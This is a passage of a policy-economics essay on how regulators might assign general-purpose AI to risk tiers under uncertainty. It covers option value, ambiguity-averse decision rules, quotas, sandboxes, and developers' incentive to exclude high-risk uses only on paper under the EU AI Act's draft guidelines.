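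Anthropic has let outside researchers study how people use Claude, through a programme with Stanford, Oxford and METR. The researchers received summaries of clusters of similar conversations. Some of the clusters were open-ended, so they could reveal uses that nobody had listed. Anthropic reviewed the open-ended clusters before sharing them and removed or redacted some, which accounted for 4.28% of the conversations for Stanford, 3.85% for Oxford and 2.96% for METR.

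Those gaps are small enough to put a limit on the harmful share. If every conversation withheld from Stanford was harmful, along with 2% of the rest, the total would be about 6%, well below the switching point of 13.3%. This limit applies only to the conversations in the study and assumes that the summaries would reveal harmful use. It also counts every harmful conversation equally, although one successful cyberattack could do more damage than thousands of offensive poems.

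### New capabilities and new uses

Usage can also change quickly after a new release. Campaign Asia reports that the share of ChatGPT messages involving multimedia grew from 2% to just over 7% in a year, with a spike in April 2025 when OpenAI released new image tools. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share reached 7.8% after another image release in April 2026. Multimedia was already a listed use, but it became much more common once the product was good at it, so a frequency measured on one version of a model may be badly wrong for the next.

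OpenAI also reports in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) that people use ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks over time. Some of the uncertainty about a new model's uses will therefore remain at release, because its users haven't yet worked out what to do with it.

A harmful use could grow as quickly as multimedia did. If a new model made a familiar kind of cyberattack cheap and easy, more people would attempt it, which would raise *p*. If the attacks also did more damage, the switching point would fall. Records of past use would not predict either change, let alone an ability that nobody expected, such as GPT-3's programming.

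### Breadth or capability?

Danger may depend more on a model's capabilities than on its breadth of use. The drug-discovery model that found possible chemical weapons was dangerous despite being specialised. The multimedia figures also point to capability, since ChatGPT was already a general-purpose product before the new image tools changed what people did with it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the usage figures don't measure harm.

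A general-purpose model is harder to test than a specialised tool. The developer of a specialised tool can test it on its one task, but a general-purpose model may improve at many tasks at once, including some that nobody has thought to test. How much damage an untested ability can do depends largely on how capable the model is. The difficulty of testing is therefore a better argument for strict duties on highly capable models than for the same duties on every general-purpose product.

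### What would narrow the range

The most useful evidence about *p* would be a random sample of uses classified by harm instead of topic. The regulator would also need to know how often the classifier makes mistakes. Suppose it flags 5% of all uses as harmful, and wrongly flags 1% of benign ones. If it catches 80% of the harmful uses, the true harmful share is about 5%. If it catches only 30% of them, the true share is about 14%, which is above the switching point. A flagged share of 5% could therefore support either tier, depending on how many harmful uses the classifier catches. An auditor could estimate that by planting known examples of misuse in the sample and counting how many are flagged.

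Evidence from police, banks and security companies would help more than a larger sample of ChatGPT messages, which would still leave out open-weight models. These organizations see the harm whichever model the offender used, but they often can't tell whether the offender used AI, and they learn only about harms somebody noticed.

Repeated samples could also show how quickly new kinds of use appear. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) studies a similar problem, in which someone draws objects one at a time and forms beliefs about whether the next will be of a kind never seen before. A regulator can treat each new sample of uses as such a draw. If few of the uses are new in kind, the list is probably close to complete for ordinary use, and the rules for ambiguity are adequate. If new kinds keep appearing after each release, the regulator has a reason to give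 the residual state more weight, though it still won't know whether the next new kind of use will be good or bad.

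## Can regulators learn before they commit?

Evidence that would reduce the uncertainty about a product takes time to collect, and the regulator has to assign the product to a tier in the meantime. The regulator can revise this default tier later, so the choice depends partly on which tier makes it easier to learn about the product and to change the tier afterward.

Some rules are harder to revise than others. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that passed the legislature in 2024 but never became law. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the $100 million threshold would have required a new bill. Winter and Bullock add that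 the AI Act lets officials amend its annexes but not its core definitions. Adding a use to the high-risk list is therefore easier than creating or abolishing a tier for unknown uses.

### Irreversible harm and option value

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) made the classic case for starting cautiously, and the economist Claude Henry made a similar one in the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it with a tract of land that someone can develop now, later or never. Development is permanent, and its future benefits are unknown until the second period. The two choices in the first period are worth:

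- Develop now: B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]
- Wait: B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

B₁ and B₂ are the net benefits in each period, 1 means developed and 0 means preserved, and θ is the unknown. Someone who waits can pick the better use after learning θ, so the maximum is inside the expectation. The *option value* of waiting is the gain over having to pick in advance:

E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

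The value of learning the facts before choosing is never negative, because choosing with the facts can't be worse on average than choosing without them. This doesn't depend on the regulator disliking risk or ambiguity.

In the tier example, suppose the payoffs arise in each of two periods, and the regulator learns after the first whether *p* is 0.02 or 0.30. The two reports have weights of 5/7 and 2/7, as before. Choosing the better tier after learning *p* is worth 5/7 × 92 + 2/7 × 30, or about 74.3.

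| Policy | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start standard, free to change | 60 | 74.3 | 134.3 |
| Start high, free to change | 50 | 74.3 | 124.3 |
| Start standard, unable to change | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Start high, unable to change | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A regulator that can always change tiers should start with the standard one. If the standard tier is permanent and the high tier is not, it should start with the high one, which gives up 10 in the first period to gain 14.3 in the second. Even if the high tier is certain to be reversible, starting high is better only if the standard tier has more than a 70% chance of being permanent.

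Regulators' chance to learn before they commit varies between products. A company can change or withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Habits can also be hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) suggest in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that schools may be unable to give up language models even if the models clearly turn out to harm learning.

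Strict rules can become permanent too. Winter and Bullock argue that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect. In the example, an 18% chance that the high tier stays in place regardless of the evidence is enough to cancel its advantage, even if the standard tier is certainly irreversible. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a manual on cost-benefit analysis, describes the same problem in climate policy, where it may be impossible to reverse the warming or to recover the money spent preventing it.

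The OECD chapter also gives a reason not to expect too much from option value. In a study it cites of Costa Rican forests, uncertainty justified more conservation, but it made much less difference than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility favours caution in more cases than economists had recognised, but not in all of them. The effect can fail when people are very unwilling to accept less now in exchange for more later.

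### When restriction stops the learning

Delay brings no gain if nothing will resolve the ignorance, as the OECD chapter points out. Someone has to produce the evidence, and for many harms of AI it may come only from use. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that learning from use generally favours faster adoption, because harms come to light sooner and regulators can react sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

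Suppose the high tier prevents the regulator from learning *p*. Starting with the high tier would then be worth 50 in the first period and 60 in the second, when the regulator, still relying on its original estimate, would switch to the standard tier. The total of 110 is less than the 120 from starting with the standard tier, even if that tier is irreversible. Starting with the high tier would be better only if it had at least a 70% chance of revealing *p*.

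Gans's argument is strongest against a ban or a long delay. A product in the high tier is still in use, and some strict duties, such as keeping logs and reporting incidents, would help the regulator learn. Other duties mainly reduce the number of products, and therefore the amount of evidence, so a regulator who wants to learn should judge each duty separately.

Winter and Bullock would keep regulation light by default and mainly impose duties that produce information, such as reports to government, audits and protection for whistleblowers. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They want governments to spend almost without limit on such preparation because they think AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. When the stakes are ordinary, the value of information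 is limited, and we can calculate that limit in the tier example.

### What a test is worth

Suppose a test could reveal before release whether *p* is 0.02 or 0.30. A regulator who uses expected value would get 74.3 with the test and 60 without it, so the test is worth up to 14.3. The gain from waiting is also 14.3, because waiting is valuable only for what the regulator learns.

Other decision rules give very different prices for the same test.

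| Rule | Best value without the test | Value with a free test | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 60 | 74.3 | 14.3 |
| α-maxmin, equal weights | 44 | 61 | 17 |
| Smooth ambiguity, *a* = 0.01 | 49.2 | 70.1 | 20.9 |
| Smooth ambiguity, *a* = 0.1 | 41.1 | 42.5 | 1.4 |
| Minimax regret | largest regret of 34 | no regret | 34 |
| Maxmin | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Moderate aversion to ambiguity makes the test more valuable, because the test removes the ambiguity and lets the regulator use the standard tier when that is safe. Extreme aversion makes the test nearly worthless. The test is worth the most under minimax regret, though its value falls to about 20 if the regulator can split deployments between the tiers.

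Under maxmin, the test is worth nothing. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) sets out how to value an experiment under this rule, which is to find the best plan for responding to each possible result and take that plan's expected value under the worst prior. Here the best plan is to use the standard tier if *p* is 0.02 and the high tier if it is 0.30. The worst prior is still 0.30, at which the plan is worth 30, the same as the high tier without a test. Learning that *p* is 0.02 would raise the product's value from 58 to 92, but that gain has no weight under maxmin.

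A worst-case regulator who had to pay even a small amount for the test would therefore refuse it, and a high-tier placement meant to last only until the facts were known would become permanent. This is a serious weakness in maxmin as a rule for *temporary* caution. If someone else pays, the regulator will still use the result and move the product out of the high tier if *p* turns out to be 0.02. Maxmin therefore works better with a burden of proof on the provider, like the one Grant and Quiggin recommend, provided the regulator controls the design of the test.

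Some information is still valuable under maxmin. In Manski's x-pox example, a test that showed which of the two treatments works would be extremely valuable, because each treatment has a different worst case. But both tiers do worst at the same probability, so learning the probability doesn't help.

Suppose the regulator could tell in advance which products people will use harmfully, and put only those in the high tier. At a 0.30 probability of harmful use, the average value would be 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 40 = 58, which is 28 more than putting everything in the high tier. A regulator who plans for the worst case should therefore be willing to pay for monitoring that identifies harmful deployments, but not for a survey that only estimates how common they are.

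### Evidence that reverses a plan

Free evidence can even leave a worst-case regulator worse off, as happened to the player in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's urn example. The invoice-sorting tool's *p* is known to be 0.10. Suppose a new test labels half of such tools green and half amber, but nobody knows whether amber tools have a *p* of 0.18 and green ones 0.02, or the reverse.

Before the test, the regulator plans to use the standard tier whatever the label, because the average *p* is 0.10 on both interpretations and the standard tier is better at that value, by 60 to 50. The label then comes back amber. The tool's *p* could now be 0.02 or 0.18, and at 0.18 the high tier is better, by 42 to 28, so the regulator moves the tool to the high tier. It would have done the same after a green label, so it loses 10 on average by looking at the result of a free test.

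Economists call this *dynamic inconsistency*. The plan that was best beforehand is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. This happens here, as with the urn, because the regulator updates every prior and then applies maxmin again. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) explains that free information can hurt someone who has to act on it, but not someone who can fall back on a plan that ignores it. The danger is realistic for AI because, as Lewis observed, it is often unclear what a capability score measures.

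Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider identified a condition in 2003 that prevents such reversals, and *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) uses it to restore consistency in a game. The set of priors must be *rectangular*, meaning it contains every combination of plausible beliefs about which result will appear and about what is true after each result. In the example, 0.18 is plausible after both amber and green, so a rectangular set must include a prior under which both kinds of tool have a *p* of 0.18. The regulator would then choose the high tier before the test too, so it would not reverse its plan afterwards.

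But the regulator knew that *p* was 0.10, and must now act as if it could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.18. The repair would put a familiar tool under strict duties just because someone had scheduled a test of it. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) shows more generally that giving a person a way to receive information can increase the ambiguity they perceive.

Interested parties could take advantage of the inconsistency. In *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency*, Cheng (2020) studies a sender who chooses what evidence a receiver gets, when both use maxmin. Ambiguous evidence pushes the receiver towards safer actions. In an earlier model, the sender gained an extra benefit from this ambiguity, and Cheng shows that the benefit came entirely from the receiver's inconsistency. Similarly, a company that wanted a rival's product in the high tier could publish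 a benchmark that nobody knew how to interpret.

A simpler remedy is for the regulator to specify in advance which results will move a product between tiers, and to ignore all others. Winter and Bullock recommend *if-then commitments*, rules that take effect only when a specified condition occurs. In the example, such a rule would keep the invoice sorter in the standard tier and preserve its value of 60. But a regulator can't write a condition for a danger nobody has thought of.

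### A fixed fee and a hard quota

Developers usually learn about their products before regulators do and have reasons not to share bad news, but the discussion so far has assumed that the regulator sees all the evidence. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) ask what a regulator should do when it doesn't know whether the developer will learn anything, what it will learn, or how quickly.

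In this model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the developer and the regulator start with the same belief about which it is. The developer chooses how far to develop the technology, learns privately along the way, and cannot undo any development. The amount of development could represent the computation used to train an AI model or how widely people use it. For any shared belief, the developer wants at least as much development as the regulator does, for example because other people bear part of the harm. The regulator sets a schedule of taxes or subsidies, and judges each schedule by its result under the worst possible learning process.

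Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a very simple schedule achieves the best guarantee:

φ(*l*) = λ if *l* ≤ L, and +∞ if *l* > L

Here *l* is the amount of development, λ is a fixed fee for taking part and L is a quota. The infinite tax means that exceeding the quota is forbidden.

The fee is the same however far below the quota the developer stops, so it doesn't distort the decision to stop. If the developer learns something alarming enough to make it stop, the regulator, which is more cautious, would want that too. The regulator sets the fee equal to what the developer would expect to gain by developing up to the quota without learning anything. Learning can only improve the developer's prospects, so it will still take part.

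The quota guards against *weak optimism*, in which the developer is confident enough to continue but the regulator, with the same information, would not be. Suppose the developer in the tier example bears only 100 of the 300 units of harm. Under ordinary duties, it expects to profit from a release if *p* is below 0.50, but society can expect to benefit only if *p* is below 0.25. If *p* is between those figures, the developer would go ahead with a release that society should expect to lose from.

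Without a quota, there is no limit to how bad the results can be. In the worst learning process, bad news might arrive at any time, and each stretch without it makes the developer just confident enough to continue. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this describes technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, since every year without a disaster looks like evidence of safety. A tax that rises linearly with development doesn't solve the problem, because the developer may become confident enough to pay it. A tax that rises steeply enough does solve it, and a hard quota is the extreme form of such a tax.

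This suggests a different kind of default for general-purpose AI. The regulator could set a quota on scale, apply ordinary duties up to it, and allow nothing beyond it without a review. This would not require a list of uses, which helps when the uses are unknown. But the regulator would need a starting belief about how likely the technology is to be harmful, because the position of the quota depends on it. The quota protects against the regulator's ignorance of what the developer will learn, but it does not settle the dispute over *p*.

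Koh and Sanguanmoo show that if the regulator is also learning, the best guarantee comes from a quota that tightens or loosens with the regulator's beliefs. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) extends the model to include learning that comes simply from the passage of time. The best policy is then a cap on how far the technology can go in each period, with no charge below the cap, and the regulator revises the cap as evidence arrives. When there are finitely many levels of technology, this is the only policy that both gives the best guarantee and that the regulator will still have reason to follow later, so it doesn't rely on a promise the regulator might break.

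The theory doesn't imply that a limit should bind today. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments was, in hindsight, premature, because further scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

### Gradual adoption by sector

Acemoglu and Lensman also favour a gradual start, but by sector rather than through a cap on the technology's total scale. In their model, every sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The new technology may prove disastrous, and some of the sectors using it would then be unable to switch back. Society learns by waiting, because a disaster seems less likely the longer nothing goes wrong.

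Their numerical example assumes a 20% chance that the technology will lead to disaster. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to appear, so after 20 quiet years Bayes' rule lowers the chance to about 8%. The example also assumes that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output and that half the sectors using the technology cannot go back. Under the best policy, full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth slows adoption because the damage grows along with the technology's capabilities, but it speeds adoption when the possible damage is small.

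These figures depend heavily on the assumption that society learns equally fast no matter how few sectors adopt the technology. Gans changes that assumption and reaches nearly the opposite recommendation. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, and that their main parameters are highly uncertain. The figures of 40 and 60 years are best read as showing how strong the case for delay can be when society can learn by waiting.

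Acemoglu and Lensman's policy advice is closer to classification by use than to a strict default. A uniform tax can slow adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt, and the most dangerous sectors may be the most profitable. They also consider a policy that lets sectors with low potential damage adopt freely and bars the rest from adopting until a set date. They prove that some version of this policy always improves on no regulation in their model, and they see the AI Act's list of high-risk uses as an example of the same approach. The regulator must know roughly which sectors could suffer the most damage, so the approach fits hiring and policing better than a use that isn't on any list.

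### Staged release and sandboxes

A staged release can reconcile the argument for waiting with the argument for learning from use. In the two-period example, suppose the regulator learns *p* only if at least 10% of deployments are in the standard tier, and that those deployments can never leave it. Putting 10% there and the rest in the high tier is worth 123.9 over the two periods, compared with 120 for starting everything in the standard tier and 110 for starting everything in the high tier, where the regulator learns nothing. Like any split between the tiers, this works only if no single deployment could cause a catastrophe.

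Winter and Bullock discuss Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. They argue that releasing a similarly capable model to everyone without warning would probably have been legal but might have caused significant harm. Giving such a model to the people who maintain the software first could let them fix some of the flaws before attackers found them.

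A regulatory sandbox is a more formal arrangement, a supervised trial with limits on time and scale. Kaivanto argues that these limits keep the consequences of a mistake small enough to justify waiting and monitoring. By the end of the trial, the company may have changed its product or business model, and the regulator may have changed its rules. Regulators first used sandboxes for financial technology, and Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a count of more than 50 jurisdictions that had one by 2020. Article 57 of the AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI.

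A trial does not need many deployments. If harmful uses make up either 2% or 30% of deployments, a regulator could usually tell which from a random sample of 20. Concluding that the rate is 30% if at least three of the 20 were harmful, and 2% otherwise, would be wrong less than 4% of the time in either case. Getting a random sample is much harder, because companies volunteer for sandboxes, their customers know that someone is watching, and fraudsters have no reason to join. A trial in three hospitals might show how well a chatbot summarises medical notes, but not how often people would use the same model to write malware.

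In 2026, the case for testing general-purpose AI in sandboxes still rests more on models like these than on measured results. Europe's high-risk duties do not apply yet, so no European sandbox can show whether the products it tested do better or worse under them. To learn anything about the default tier, regulators would have to follow those products after they leave the sandbox and compare them with similar products that never took part.

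## Do developers narrow their declared uses on paper?

If strict duties apply to every general-purpose system that might have a high-risk use, a company's cheapest response may be to forbid that use in the product's instructions. The product then moves to the standard tier, even though the software is the same and the customers may be too. The regulator knows no more about its actual uses than before.

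### The Council's exemption of 2022

The member states' version of the AI Act would have let providers avoid the high-risk requirements by narrowing their declared uses. Article 4b of the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) would otherwise have applied those requirements to general-purpose systems that "may be used" as high-risk systems or as parts of them. The Commission would first have had up to 18 months to adapt the requirements to general-purpose AI, and providers would then have checked their own compliance. Because these duties depended on a system's possible high-risk uses rather than its intended purpose, a provider could not have avoided them merely by declaring no purpose.

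Article 4c exempted any provider that had explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions or accompanying information. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A provider that detected or heard about misuse had to take proportionate measures to stop it.

The good-faith condition is hard to apply. Any company with millions of users has reason to think that some will ignore the instructions, so on a strict reading almost nobody qualifies for the exemption. On a loose reading, a company qualifies unless it knows of a particular incident. The duty to stop misuse is also weak because it begins only when the provider learns of misuse, so a provider that doesn't look for it has less to do.

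Bitkom, a German association of digital companies, opposed regulating general-purpose AI in the Act but proposed amendments in case lawmakers did so anyway. Its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022) proposes that a provider should have to exclude only reasonably foreseeable high-risk uses. The exclusion would fail if the provider promoted the system for such uses, but not merely because it had reason to expect misuse. Inspectors could apply this test more easily, because a company's advertising is easier to check than what it expected. But companies could also pass it more easily, because they could stop advertising a use even if their customers continued it.

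A year later, negotiators were considering nearly the opposite rule. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) describes a compromise under which providers would have had to list a system's possible high-risk uses in its instructions and make it comply with adapted requirements if customers could use it directly in at least one high-risk scenario. The final Act contains neither rule and classifies these systems by intended purpose, which left open how to interpret the purpose of a product sold for almost anything.

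### The Commission's draft guidelines

In May 2026, the Commission issued draft guidelines on the high-risk category. In paragraph 11, it asks providers to describe a system's intended use unambiguously, including the various contexts if there are several. Under paragraph 12, if a provider presents a system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and does not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

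A provider cannot avoid the high-risk category by excluding a use in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote that use. Suppose a company advertises an office assistant for every department, shows a recruiter using it to rank applicants, and forbids recruitment in its terms. Under paragraph 12, the assistant is high-risk. To avoid this, the company would have to describe the limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials. Under paragraph 13, the provider makes this assessment itself, supervised by national market surveillance authorities.

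DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) calls the result a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. This is the closest Europe has come to a strict default for general-purpose systems. But the presumption rests on the provider's failure to exclude high-risk uses already on the Act's lists, not on ignorance of how the system will be used. A use nobody has thought of remains outside the high-risk category, however broadly the provider advertises.

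Paragraph 12 also does not fit neatly with paragraph 10, where the Commission separates intended use from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under paragraph 12, foreseeability helps determine the intended purpose. Ranking applicants with a chatbot counts as intended use unless the provider has consistently excluded it, in which case it is misuse.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines also appear to be still a draft. The consultation closed on 23 July, and *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, by the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, does not include adoption in its list of official developments. The Commission could therefore still change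 paragraph 12 before the high-risk duties begin to apply in December 2027.

### Who is responsible when the purpose changes?

Business groups want the draft EU guidelines changed. In *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, Borak (2026) reported their concern that the draft would put general-purpose AI in the high-risk category. BSA makes the argument most fully in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026). It argues that because a general-purpose system can serve many purposes, no provider can technically rule out every foreseeable high-risk use. If providers must do so to stay out of the category, classification depends on what a system can do rather than what it is for, and nearly every general-purpose system counts as high-risk. BSA wants the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible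 and foreseeable uses.

BSA adds that Article 25 of the Act already assigns responsibility. By the Commission's summary in paragraph 14, another company takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that uses an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants would be in the last group. BSA argues in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) that any high-risk use of a general-purpose system by a customer counts as a change of intended purpose. The original provider may be unable to see or control what the customer does, and BSA thinks one clearly accountable company serves regulators and users better.

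BSA's argument is partly circular. A customer changes a system's purpose only if the original purpose did not already include the high-risk use, and paragraph 12 determines whether it did. The rule on changed purposes also covers only systems that are not yet high-risk. If the provider's own marketing has already made a system high-risk, an employer who uses it as advertised has not changed its purpose. BSA's argument is stronger where a provider has consistently excluded hiring and an employer uses the system for hiring anyway.

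Article 25 also makes it more attractive to exclude high-risk uses on paper. When a customer becomes the new provider by changing a system's purpose, the original provider must normally cooperate and hand over the technical information the customer needs. It does not have to hand over the documentation if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An exclusion can therefore spare the provider both its own duties and the work of helping the customer meet theirs.

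The customer may be badly placed to take over the provider's responsibilities. A small recruitment firm that rents a model online has no access to the training data, yet it could become responsible for the quality of that data because one employee pasted in job applications. In January 2025 Luca Bertuzzi of the news service MLex warned of significant risk for companies that don't track how their staff use AI. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil society group, has asked the Commission to specify when deployers assume a provider's responsibilities. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

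### Can providers fence uses off?

Abel Dantas, who represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the AI Act's Advisory Forum, thinks BSA's side has misread paragraph 12. In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, he says the paragraph makes a system high-risk only if the provider presents it as able to do anything and does not genuinely limit it. He also rejects the claim that providers cannot limit their models. ChatGPT's developers have trained it to refuse requests for help with bombs and biological weapons, so they already know how to restrict a capability.

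He thinks an honest provider can comply for the high-risk uses, comply for the whole system, or build a version that excludes those uses. It can also argue openly that a particular use does not belong on the list. His example is student grading, which a careful AI system might do more fairly than schools do now.

Refusals show that blocking is possible, although users sometimes get around them. But ranking job applicants is harder to block than bomb-making, because the request looks like ordinary office work. DLA Piper explains that, under the draft guidelines, tools that filter, score or rank candidates will typically be high-risk, while tools that only structure the data in CVs, detect duplicates or plan interviews may not be. A filter would have to allow a request to put CVs in a table but refuse a request to put the best ones at the top.

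Even an accurate filter for high-risk uses would block a lot of legitimate work. Suppose 1% of requests are for high-risk uses, and the filter catches 90% of them but wrongly refuses 2% of the rest. About 69% of the refused requests would then be for ordinary uses. Most high-risk uses are also lawful. The EU allows employers to use AI for hiring under strict duties, but nobody wants to allow bomb-making advice on similar terms.

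Both sides read more into paragraph 12 than the Commission wrote. BSA describes it as requiring providers to prevent every high-risk use, and Dantas as requiring "a real exclusion". The text requires consistent limits or exclusions, and its detailed requirements are about how the provider describes them. It does not mention filters, monitoring or refusals. A company that removed every recruiter from its advertisements and stated the exclusion clearly in all its documents might satisfy the paragraph without blocking anything. A provider whose documents contradict each other would not meet the draft's requirements, but one with consistent documents might, even if its customers use the system in ways those documents exclude.

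### Usage policies and marketing

Some evidence suggests that providers have begun to narrow their declared uses. Bertuzzi reported in January 2025 that some providers of general-purpose systems were trying to reduce their exposure to the Act by excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable-use policies. The high-risk duties were then due to apply in August 2026. Bertuzzi's report does not show how many providers did this or whether any lost customers.

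DLA Piper observes that many providers of general-purpose AI explicitly mention human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions in their marketing. All of these touch areas on the Act's high-risk list, though not every task within them is high-risk. If the same companies exclude these uses in their policies, they are promoting the uses while disclaiming the duties attached to them. The two reports describe providers in general, so they don't establish how often a single company does both.

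In its response to the consultation, BSA says that providers often use contract terms and product documents to communicate a product's limits, and it asks for examples of when such limits are sufficient. It also proposes that a system should not be high-risk if the provider presents it as designed for general use and clearly not developed for specific high-risk uses, which almost any chatbot provider could do in one sentence.

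An exclusion can also be honest. A company that has never tested its model on job applications gives employers useful information by telling them not to use it for hiring. A regulator could check whether an exclusion is honest by comparing how customers used the model before and after the policy changed. If the same share of customers still used it to rank applicants, and the provider knew this and did nothing, the exclusion existed only on paper. Nobody has published such a comparison, and until the high-risk duties apply, no authority has much reason to demand one.

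### How medical device law handles intended use

Makers of medical devices have faced the same incentive for decades. Much like the AI Act, the European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 defines intended purpose by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and in the clinical evaluation. The regulation's preamble excludes general-purpose software, even when people use it in a healthcare setting, so a spreadsheet does not become a medical device when a nurse records temperatures in it.

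The Court of Justice applied the earlier version of these rules in *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012). BioSemi sold a system that recorded the electrical activity of the human brain, and a competitor argued that it was a medical device and needed certification. BioSemi replied that it did not intend the system for medical use. The court held that such a product is a medical device only if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, and that being capable of medical use is not enough. The ruling concerns a different law, but it would help BSA if the dispute over paragraph 12 reached the same court.

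The US Food and Drug Administration considers more than the label when it determines a product's intended use. It defines intended use by the *objective intent* of those responsible for the product, which it can infer from what they say, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. A company can be liable for a broader use that its sales staff promote, even if the label gives only a narrow one. But in 2021 the agency amended its rules to state that it will not infer a new intended use for an approved device solely because the company knows that doctors use it that way.

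Paragraph 12 resembles the American approach in considering the provider's overall presentation, not just a disclaimer, but it may go further by giving weight to uses that are merely foreseeable. The analogy with medicine also fails because the users differ. A doctor who uses a device for an unapproved purpose has professional training and is accountable for the result, while a manager who asks a chatbot to pick the best applicant may not know that the law treats this use differently.

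### A developer's choice

An example with invented numbers shows when paper exclusion pays. The figures are profits to a developer, so they are on a different scale from the values to society in the tier example. The developer can do one of three things:

- Declare broad uses and accept the high tier. It earns 100 and spends 30 on compliance, which leaves 70.
- Exclude high-risk uses on paper. A few careful customers leave, so it earns 95 and has no compliance costs.
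- Block high-risk uses in the software. It loses more customers and the product becomes less useful, so it earns 60.

If nobody checks, the developer excludes the uses on paper. This leaves it 25 better off than its next best choice would, so only an expected penalty above 25 will deter it. If the authorities have a 10% chance of detecting the evasion, the fine must exceed 250, which is more than the product earns. At a 50% chance, a fine above 50 is enough.

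| | Compliance costs 30 | Compliance costs 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Declare broadly | 70 | 55 |
| Exclude on paper, before any penalty | 95 | 95 |
| Really block | 60 | 60 |
| Expected penalty needed to deter paper exclusion | more than 25 | more than 35 |
| Fine needed at a 10% chance of detection | more than 250 | more than 350 |
| Best choice once paper exclusion is deterred | Declare broadly | Really block |

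A developer does better by blocking high-risk uses than by making a broad declaration whenever compliance costs more than 40. Heavier duties can therefore push developers to remove high-risk uses instead of making them safe. They also make it harder to deter developers from excluding those uses only on paper, because developers gain more by doing so.

Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* confirms that market surveillance authorities can penalise a provider for misclassifying a high-risk system. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 caps the fine for breaching a provider's duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A large company with a turnover of €10 billion and a 10% chance of being caught would therefore face an expected fine of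 at most €30 million, or 0.3% of turnover. That probably exceeds the paperwork costs for one product but may not exceed the cost of a long delay.

The fine is a weaker deterrent for a small company. If its turnover is €2 million, the maximum fine is €60,000, so with a 10% chance of detection the expected fine is at most €6,000. The official estimate of first-year compliance costs was €14,000 to €22,500, so excluding high-risk uses only on paper would be cheaper than complying. The company could also lose its reputation or have to withdraw the product, which may deter it more than the fine.

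The best choice for the developer may not be the best for society. In the earlier example, four fifths of the model's deployments are in office work and one fifth in sensitive work, and the average probability of harmful use is 0.10. If the developer excludes the sensitive uses only on paper, both kinds of work continue under ordinary duties. If it blocks them, society avoids the harm from the sensitive work but also loses the benefit.

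| Developer's choice | Profit to the developer | Value to society |
|---|---|---|
| Declare broadly, with strict duties on everything | 70 | 50 |
| Exclude on paper | 95 | 60 |
| Really block | 60 | 67.2 |

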